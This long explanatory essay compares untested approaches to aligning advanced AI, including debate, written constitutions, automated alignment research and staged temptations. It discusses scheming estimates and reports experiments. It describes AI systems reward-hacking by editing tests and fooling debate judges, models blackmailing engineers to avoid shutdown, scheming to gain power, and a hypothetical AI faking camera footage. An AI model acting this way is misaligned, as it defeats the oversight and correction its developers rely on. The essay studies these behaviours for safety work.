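# Choosing between untested ways of aligning advanced AI

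## The decision, and why no approach has a track record

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to have the aims and conduct their developers intend. For the most advanced systems, someone has to choose among several approaches before anyone has seen one work on a system that capable, because no such system exists yet and they are still deciding whether to build one.

A company's management, its board or a regulator may have to decide on a training proposal, which is a plan for producing a particular AI system. The plan includes an alignment approach, the method meant to make the system behave as intended. The deciders can approve the proposal, refuse it or delay it. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The deciders can also attach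 conditions, such as outside evaluators inside the company or a limit on what customers may do with the finished system. If they have more than one proposal, they can choose between them.

This last option is often missing from public debate, which is mostly about whether to go ahead at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, recalls people picturing AI as a roll of the dice with some fixed chance of disaster. He thinks this is wrong because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the system and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. One can accept this without sharing his further belief that the right choices would make the risks very small.

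Refusing also has risks. In the talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, alignment researcher Buck (2023) imagines a company called Magma that could deploy a very powerful system. In Buck's terms, Magma faces inaction risk, the risk that another developer's system causes a catastrophe if Magma does nothing, and accident risk, the risk that its own system causes one if it goes ahead. Most plans trade one against the other.

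### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run a model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust it to get better at guessing what comes next. Guessing text is useful mainly because, as Buck explains, it is one of the cheapest ways to produce a system with a lot of knowledge about the world. Developers then fine-tune the model by showing it examples of helpful answers, having people rate its own attempts, and adjusting it towards the answers people liked. The rating stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

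In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead of a person. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) names such automatic checks as a core driver of recent progress. It also says that when developers set the checks up slightly wrong, models learn to edit the tests so that they always pass. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing the task.

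Buck divides the ways such training can end in disaster into two kinds. Either the people rating the model's work couldn't tell good work from bad and so rewarded the wrong thing, or they rated it accurately and the model did something catastrophic later, when it had the chance. Current approaches mostly target one problem or the other.

### Four alignment approaches

One approach is to write down how the model should behave, and why, and train on the document. Anthropic does this for its model Claude with *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the basic technique: during training the model criticises and revises its own answers using the written principles, so the developers rely less on human ratings. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to generate training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. An earlier version was a list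 of standalone rules, but the current one gives reasons, because Anthropic hopes a model that has learned them will cope with situations no rule covers. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

Developers can also vary when they introduce the document. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, introduced it between pretraining and fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on which document they had been trained on earlier. The examples of good conduct did not fully determine what a model learned from them, so a proposal that describes only its fine-tuning may leave out something that affects the model's values.

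Debate is meant to make the ratings more reliable. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could never find the flaw in an answer alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports training a model this way on mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another attacked it, and a smaller model judged the exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the fraction against. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

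In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the team had to cap its word count. The choice of judge also matters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but mostly brought no comparable gain for weaker AI judges and sometimes harmed their accuracy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concentrates on settings where a few bad actions cannot do enormous damage, but the decision here is hard because in some settings they can.

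A more ambitious plan is to have AI systems do the alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an early trial in which AI agents worked on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and beat methods proposed by 28 experienced human researchers. The humans got one attempt each, without iterating, so the comparison favored the agents. In a follow-up more relevant to this decision, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on fixing an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The scores come from benchmarks and simulated conversations, and the team did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks.

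The fourth approach targets the danger that a model will behave well only until it has real power. Buck calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him. Lear could have tested his daughters by announcing the handover but keeping power for another week to see how they behaved. Similarly, developers could construct situations in which a model appears to have a real opportunity to do something terrible, and train against that behavior whenever the model takes the opportunity.

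Most real proposals will mix these four approaches, so whoever is deciding will usually be comparing mixtures. All four have produced some encouraging results, which raises the question of whether to choose the one that has done best so far.

### Why earlier success does not carry over

Here, a track record means results from using an approach on systems as capable, and in situations as consequential, as those now proposed. No approach has one, for four separate reasons.

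The most obvious reason no approach has a track record is that the proposed system does not exist yet. Developers can test its predecessors or smaller versions of it, but they can't test the system itself until training has begun, and the board has to approve the training before that.

Methods also have to change as systems change. Anthropic had trained its models' conduct mainly on human ratings of chat, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Then the models began to act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits tests that placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. The models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic now believes the main cause was that the chat training had failed to discourage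 behaviour learned in pretraining. New training methods fixed the problem, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that test. This is good news about alignment research, but the old approach also had a good record until the models' situation changed, and the developers found out that it was no longer enough when the models misbehaved.

Test results are also hard to interpret. A capable model may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested, or because it is scheming, which means behaving well in training or testing to gain power later. Since a trustworthy model would also behave well, good behaviour alone doesn't show that a model is trustworthy. Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

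Finally, nobody could undo the worst failure. Science recovers from many mistakes because later experiments expose them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But if an over-optimistic assessment leads a company to deploy an AI system that then takes control, there may be no chance to run later experiments and correct the mistake.

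Without this last fact, the other three would be ordinary engineering problems. Companies routinely develop products that don't exist yet, using new methods and imperfect tests, and fix what breaks.

### Before and after

The strongest version of this worry is about timing. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the future into two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to take over, so developers can test them and survive any failure. In the second, a system or group of systems could take over if it aimed to. All the safe testing therefore happens before the reliance that matters.

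More testing does not obviously help, because the tests are meant to show what a system would do if it had a real option of taking over, and it has no such option during the tests. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you learn little from his good conduct about what he would do with an army.

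The King Lear approach tests a system by staging fake opportunities for it to misbehave. If Anyone Builds It replies that a system that falls for a fake opportunity is, for that reason, less capable than the one you are worried about. Reading the system's internal workings would not avoid the difficulty, since you would need a theory of how those workings change as the system grows more capable, and that theory would be untested in the same way. Even a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions, as Newtonian mechanics does near the speed of light despite its huge number of successful predictions. Almost the only early hints of that failure were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in the orbit of Mercury.

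Some evidence supports a modest version of the point about staging. Anthropic reports that training a model on staged temptations very close to those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on conversations in which the model advises a human with an ethical problem reduced misbehaviour far more, even though those conversations look nothing like the test. So good conduct can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but none of the situations studied included a real chance to take over.

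The main reply to the argument is that capability rises in steps, so nobody has to jump from today's systems to a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues set out this plan formally in order to criticise it. It starts with Agent 0, which people have good evidence is not scheming (the word here covers any covert pursuit of a hidden objective). Agent 0 helps produce the evidence about Agent 1, which is only a little more capable. Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. If each gap is small, each agent may be able to do the work needed for the next.

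The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the underlying difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", adds some reasons for hope. People sometimes know how someone will behave in a situation that has never arisen. For example, you can be confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you, even though your friend has never had the chance. Engineers landed on the moon at the first attempt. A system has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, which are far fewer than the conceivable ones. And if it rejects a real opportunity to take over, that is meaningful evidence about the whole approach, and the system can help with the next step.

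It also matters how similar each step is to the next. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents and deceive, so Amodei thinks we can learn a great deal from them. That supports the stepwise reply, as long as the steps stay small. But Amodei warns that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. Faster progress means either larger steps or less time to learn from each one.

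The reply has other weak points. Carlsmith observes that safe tests get scarcer as systems get more capable. For example, a system that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on ordinary computers, even for a test. The safety assessment also has to be right at every step. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right and the steps are independent, all ten assessments in a ten-step sequence will be right only about 60% of the time. The steps probably aren't independent, since an approach that has worked once is more likely to work again, so the true figure could well be higher. It could also be lower if the later steps are harder.

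The stepwise reply seems to shrink the gap between before and after without closing it. At some step, a system will have a real option of taking over for the first time, and all the evidence about how it will respond will come from systems that had no such option. The two sides disagree about how much that one difference matters, and no experiment available before that step can fully settle the question.

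### Deep uncertainty, and how to update anyway

This disagreement is an example of deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that yields them, or how to value the outcomes. In 2023 Buck put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10–20% if companies followed a plan like the one in the talk and deployed transformative AI within ten years. Amodei thinks careful choices could make the risks very small, while *If Anyone Builds It* calls the whole attempt "legitimately insane". These views rest on rival models of how systems change as they become more capable. The parties also value the outcomes differently. Amodei gives great weight to curing disease and to keeping authoritarian states from building AI first, while Buck thinks getting the benefits a decade sooner is not worth a massive risk.

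People who start far apart can still agree on how evidence should move them. The standard rule is Bayesian updating, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, multiply:

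new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained with a proposed approach would pass a certain test 90% of the time if the approach produces systems that stay safe once they have real power, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. A board member who began at odds of 1 to 1 that the approach works in this sense moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. A more sceptical colleague who began at 1 to 9 moves to 3 to 9, or 25%. A fail would have been stronger evidence, since its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and it would take the first member from 50% down to about 12%.

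Now suppose an unsafe model would recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it also passes 90% of the time. The ratio of the two pass rates is then 1, and a pass should not change anyone's estimate of whether the model is safe.

If a second test is independent of the first and just as good, its ratio multiplies the odds again, and the sceptic reaches 9 to 9, or even odds. If it has the same blind spot as the first, so that an unsafe model that passed the first is as likely as a safe model to pass the second, passing it leaves the odds unchanged. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as one of the main ways a safety assessment could go badly wrong even though no single piece of evidence is mistaken, and they expect the problem to get worse when AI agents with the same training produce the research.

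If two approaches both pass a test that is equally informative about each, the odds that each is safe rise by the same factor and their ranking doesn't change. The test can therefore be good evidence that each approach is safe without helping anyone choose between them.

The rule does not remove deep uncertainty, because people can disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the starting odds. Someone who accepts the before-and-after argument thinks an unsafe system would pass nearly as often as a safe one, and might put the ratio for a typical test at 1.1. Someone who trusts the stepwise reply expects unsafe systems to slip up at the weaker stages, and might put it at 3. With starting odds of 1 to 9, the first person needs twenty-four independent passes to reach even odds, while the second needs two.

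## Theoretical arguments for and against a training proposal

Developers can't test a system before they build it, but they can reason about it. A convincing argument that a proposal will produce a safe system would be very useful to a board when the proposal has no track record. Researchers have tried several ways to produce such arguments and to find flaws in them.

### Four criteria, with debate as the example

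Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven proposals that use current machine learning. Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. He thought earlier work had concentrated on whether the training objective was a good one and had neglected whether the model would adopt it. He asks four questions about each proposal:

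- Outer alignment: if the model really pursued the objective in its training, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will the training produce a model that pursues that objective, and not some other aim that earns the same rewards?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train this way without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system be good enough at the things people want advanced AI for?

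The last two are on the list because doing nothing also counts as a proposal. It is very safe in itself, but Hubinger calls it unacceptable because it does not change what would have happened anyway, which is the inaction risk that Magma faces. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, makes the same point using the term "alignment tax", meaning the extra cost of building a system safely, and says that developers will build something else if the tax is too high.

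Debate shows how the criteria work. In Hubinger's version, two copies of one model, Alice and Bob, debate before a human judge. Each can cross-examine earlier versions of the other. They can also use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to look for deceptive thinking in each other and show any they find to the judge.

Outer alignment then depends on whether giving honest, helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. If it is, a well-trained Alice will defend honest answers, since she chooses her own position. But some true positions may be harder to defend than false ones, perhaps because the arguments for them have more parts.

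Inner alignment looks harder. The debaters have to learn to catch deception in each other, and the obvious way to teach them is with examples of deceptive models. But developers would have to create those models, which they are trying to avoid. Developers also can't penalise all insincerity, because the debater Bob has to argue for an answer it may not believe.

On training competitiveness, debate resembles the self-play that produced strong programs for Go and StarCraft, except that debate needs a human judge. Developers could train a model to stand in for the judge, which would be cheaper but would add new ways to fail. Kenton and colleagues, who used a model as the judge, think the players will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

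In theory, debate does best on performance competitiveness. A proof shows that arbitrarily strong debaters could convince a time-limited judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions can take exponentially long even to check. As Hubinger notes, no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical advantage may be small.

These four answers show what a board would give up by choosing one proposal over another, though they don't add up to a score. For example, STEM AI would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it learned little about people and was worse at tricking them. The model could still be enormously valuable, but it could not help with alignment research, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people. Its inventions might also make dangerous AI easier to build. A company that wants its first advanced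 system to help align the second should probably reject STEM AI, but one that mainly wants new medicines might accept it.

### Training stories

Some proposals don't fit the criteria well. In Microscope AI, developers train a model purely to predict data, then use transparency tools to find out what it has learned, and people make the decisions. Asking whether the model would pursue the right objective makes little sense, because it isn't meant to pursue any objective.

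In 2021 Hubinger proposed a more general format, the training story, which has two parts. The training goal describes in some detail how the desired model would work internally and explains why any such model would be safe and useful. The training rationale explains why training would produce such a model rather than one of the many others that would score equally well.

For Microscope AI, the training goal is a model that only predicts, using concepts people can understand. The rationale is that the simplest good predictor will hopefully be of this kind, and that developers will halt training if their tools detect the model searching for ways to achieve something. Writing this out makes it easier to see where it might be wrong. The training data describe people who make plans, so learning to predict them may teach the model to plan. The model also may not use concepts people understand,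 since image classifiers recognise cats by different cues from the ones people use. For each assumption, decision-makers can ask what happens if it is false, and especially whether anyone would notice before deployment.

In a 2022 distillation of Hubinger's idea, the author tried this on several of the eleven proposals and found two underspecified. One was STEM AI, which restricts what the model studies without describing the model that should result. The other rewards AI agents for honesty and cooperation in a shared environment and then checks them with transparency tools. Nobody had described an internal process that would keep such an agent cooperative outside that environment. The author concluded that rewarding cooperation might still help but was far from a sufficient plan.

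Companies' plans can have the same problem. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* reconstructs the training story behind OpenAI's plan to build an AI alignment researcher. The training goal is a language model that is safe because it has no goals of its own and can do only alignment research. This description is hard to reconcile with the automated researchers of 2026, which worked for many hours towards measurable targets. A proposal to use agents like those would need a different training goal and a different explanation of why they would be safe.

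### What the debate proofs guarantee

Whether the honest debater wins is partly a mathematical question, which theorists have studied since 2018. They treat the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers simple questions, and ask which hard questions two debaters can settle while consulting it only a few times. In the original version, Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can check the disputed claim directly. This can save the judge a lot of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a construction in which the judge checks only the step where Bob alleges an error.

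The original proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real models have limited power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but neither can work out which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in experiments.

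*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If Alice is right, the reward is larger the further off the estimate was. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only 0.1, and repeating the same trick in the next round would leave Bob off by at most 0.01.

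Under the resulting theorem, an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. An honest Bob, using comparable computing effort, can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if the argument is unstable. So when an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it even if it is correct, but it does not start rewarding bad arguments, which seems the better way for a safety method to fail.

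A guarantee that holds only on average is still worrying here, since a debater could be honest on nearly every question and dishonest on the one that could cause a catastrophe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question. In this protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

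It works by random checking. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers on some topic support a conclusion, when most do not. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from those she listed as supportive, the chance that it is false is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If Alice had instead claimed that 50 papers out of 99 supported the conclusion, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rules let Bob win immediately by showing that an argument is that delicate.

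In the general result, ρ measures how sensitive each step is, and in the first example ρ is 4. If the debate goes down d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions would give a 99% chance of catching Alice. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take about 9.5 billion checks. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, so further progress will need a more detailed account of how people judge.

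These theorems may not carry over to an actual training run. People make mistakes that an oracle does not. Important questions may not break down stably, and "would this system stay safe if it had real power?" could easily be one of them. A proof that honesty is the best strategy also doesn't show that training will find it, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on supervising stronger systems. The critic also has to learn to object. In a protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, the side defending the answer wins automatically if the cross-examiner never objects, so a silent critic would let any answer through. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes its own argument as "not strong with current techniques".

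### How likely is scheming?

Even if debate rewarded honesty perfectly, a model that gave honest answers throughout training could still be scheming. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely this is.

His main argument is that a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, and power helps with almost any long-term goal, then models with many different long-term goals have a reason to do well in training. A model that does well because it wants what its developers want needs a much more specific set of goals. Training might therefore produce a goal that leads to scheming and then reinforce it, because the model performs well.

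Carlsmith also gives reasons to think scheming is less likely. Scheming may not be a good way to gain power, for instance because later training might change the goals the model was trying to protect. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about how to behave, which might lower its score in training. Developers may be able to strengthen the pressures against scheming on purpose. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

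Those conditions matter when comparing proposals. Most proposals for useful agents would meet them, but Microscope AI would not if it worked as intended, because its model would have no goals. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculated result. Counting the goals that would motivate scheming doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Similarly, a network could memorise its training examples in many ways, but that doesn't show it will fail on new ones.

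In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith treats scheming as one of three ways handing alignment research to AI could fail, but thinks people have "a real shot" at doing it safely. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. Hubinger is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he accepts that companies have dealt with some inner alignment failures, such as models taking on a misaligned persona, but he regards these as the easy version of the problem. The experimental evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, training cut scheming behaviour about thirtyfold in two OpenAI models but also made them more aware of their situation, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

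### Looking for any way to fail

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, applies a much harsher standard. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between proposing an algorithm that might align a model and looking for a plausible story in which the model ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. He rejects the algorithm if he finds one such story, even an unlikely one.

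Christiano starts with human ratings. A system could predict what its cameras would show under each of many plans, and choose the plan whose predicted video people like best. If the system understands the world better than the raters do, it might find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows the raters fake footage they would like. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he sees no reason it couldn't, so ratings alone fail his test.

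Debate and other methods that give the raters AI assistants are meant to fix this, but he describes how they could fail too. The system might form its picture of the world through a process too complex for anyone to divide into pieces that a debater could explain. People would then have to either trust predictions they couldn't check or do without them and fall behind.

The next proposal was to search only among models of the world that people can understand. Christiano's first story of how this could fail involved an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. That is impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He revised the story to use a less detailed simulation and concluded that this version could probably happen.

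One objection is that the method would rule out every proposal, because critics can always imagine some circumstance that the developers overlooked. Christiano replies that a failure story has to explain how the oversight leads to catastrophe, and has to stay consistent as he adds detail. He agrees that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an approach for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. Even then, he doesn't expect a literal proof of safety, and he thinks most of the remaining work would be practical.

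Theoretical arguments are more useful to a board for finding questions than for choosing between proposals. Human ratings and debate both fail in theory, but one of them may still be the best option available. The board can, however, ask the developers of a debate proposal what would happen if the system knew something that no debater could explain, and whether they could detect this.

Later work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, aims to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Running the model many times isn't enough, because a million trials would probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. ARC would instead make the estimate by analysing the model's internal structure. So far, this kind of analysis has worked for much simpler quantities, such as the average output of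 a basic neural network on random inputs, where it can far outperform sampling.

### Ranking approaches by false positives

Christiano's test gives a yes or no for each approach. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) suggests a way to compare approaches. A false positive is an approach that people trust but that fails, and a false negative is one that people reject but that would have worked. Worley expects outcomes to cluster around complete success and existential catastrophe. If so, false positives are much worse than false negatives, so other things being equal, people should prefer approaches that rest on fewer doubtful assumptions.

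In a later post, Worley used this to rank three broad approaches by safety. Ambitious value learning, where an AI learns what people want and gives it to them, came first. Iterated amplification, where people work with an AI to produce a better one and then repeat the process, came second. Worley includes debate in this family. The third approach, building a system around a theory of decision-making that would make it care about the right things from the outset, came last.

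The ranking relies only on claims about which risks include which others, so it needs no probabilities. Worley argues that iterated amplification has all the risks of value learning, since the AI still has to infer what people care about, plus the risk that the repetitions also amplify something else. The decision-theory approach is riskier still, because its designers have to get it right far in advance, whereas iteration gives people regular chances to stop and check.

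This ranking looks fragile, although it is attractive to compare approaches without agreeing on any numbers. The chances to stop and check count in favour of iteration in one comparison but are left out of the other. If they counted in both, iteration might well rank above value learning. Worley concedes that the categories are very broad and that the decision-theory approach is something of a straw man. The rule is also flawed if people use it alone, because it would favour building nothing, which is the surest way to avoid false positives.

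### When the argument itself may be wrong

Any of these arguments might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Their test case was the safety reports for particle colliders, but the point applies to any argument that a disaster is very unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The argument only provides P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if it is sound. The probability that matters to a decider is

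P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a company presents an argument that its proposal carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The board thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 25%. Then

P(X) = 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0508

or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times the company's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company refined its argument until it gave a risk of 0.01%, the total would still be about 5%. Halving the chance of a flaw would bring it down to about 2.6%.

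These inputs are invented, and a board would have to find its own. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 published biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. Arguments about advanced AI are probably less reliable, because the field is young and nobody can check the conclusions against a real case. Mathematical arguments can also be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint of their paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of them found and fixed the error.

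Ord and colleagues recommend considering the theory, the model and the calculations separately, since each can fail while the others are fine. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating, and rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. For debate, the weakest part is probably the model, which uses an oracle as the judge and assumes that hard questions break down stably. Having more mathematicians check the proof would not make those assumptions any more likely to be true.

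The formula also applies to arguments that disaster is almost certain. If an argument puts the risk at 99% and the other two numbers stay the same, the total falls to about 84%.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two arguments has a 20% chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, would show that the risk is 0.1%. The chance that both are flawed is only 4%, so the total risk falls to about 1.1%. Two arguments for debate that both rely on stability would lower the risk much less.

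Accounting for possible flaws in the arguments can reverse a choice between proposals. Suppose a second proposal comes with an argument that its risk is 1%, ten times the first company's figure, but the argument is simpler and has only a 5% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flaw is still 25%, the total risk is about 2.2%, less than half that of the first proposal. The comparison depends heavily on that 25%, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part of the formula to estimate. It can also differ between proposals, and should be lower for one whose developers would probably notice a failure while they could still stop the training.

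## Experiments on today's models

Researchers can use existing models to check some of the assumptions behind arguments about a training proposal. They can study a stand-in model, a weaker or deliberately flawed model used in place of the advanced system, to see whether a method removes or detects its faults. They can also audit a newly trained model before its developer releases it. A board deciding whether to start training can use results from stand-in models, but it can only use audits of earlier models.

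### Ten faults in small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the experiment in which AI agents beat 28 human researchers. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, now has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The team chose ten known faults and, for each, an open model that had it. These models have roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. The team picked models that already did badly on the relevant tests, so it didn't have to build the faults in, but it avoided models that did so badly that they might lack the ability to do the task.

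For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of published methods, wrote up the one it would try, and sent its code to a monitoring model for approval. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other copies could build on it. The copies never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from training the small model to imitate a stronger one.

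The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 85% on a test has closed 75% of its gap to 100% (0.45/0.60). Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one test, so the agents could not succeed by doing well on one and ignoring the rest.

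| Fault | What the tests look for | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
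| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
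| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The gains carried over to tests the agents had not worked on. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test hidden from all the agents. It did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to provoke the fault and another scores the worst thing the target does. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for a single test, the gains did not generalise, so a board should be wary of a proposal whose evidence comes from one benchmark.

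Some of the gains may have come with losses in other abilities. Chen and colleagues excluded methods that clearly damaged general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test they could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. On a test of following precise instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on school mathematics. These drops are within the margin of error and may partly be noise, but it is suspicious that all ten methods scored lower on following instructions. In Hubinger's terms, the methods' performance competitiveness may be worse than it appears from the headline figures.

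The agents' advantage over people is smaller than it sounds. The 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and spent up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat theirs on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. It also had the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is.

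The agents also depended on published human research. In one sycophancy run without the survey of published methods, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was only one run, but it suggests the agents would do worse on a fault nobody had studied. They also converged on familiar techniques, with 98% of their methods for sycophancy training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

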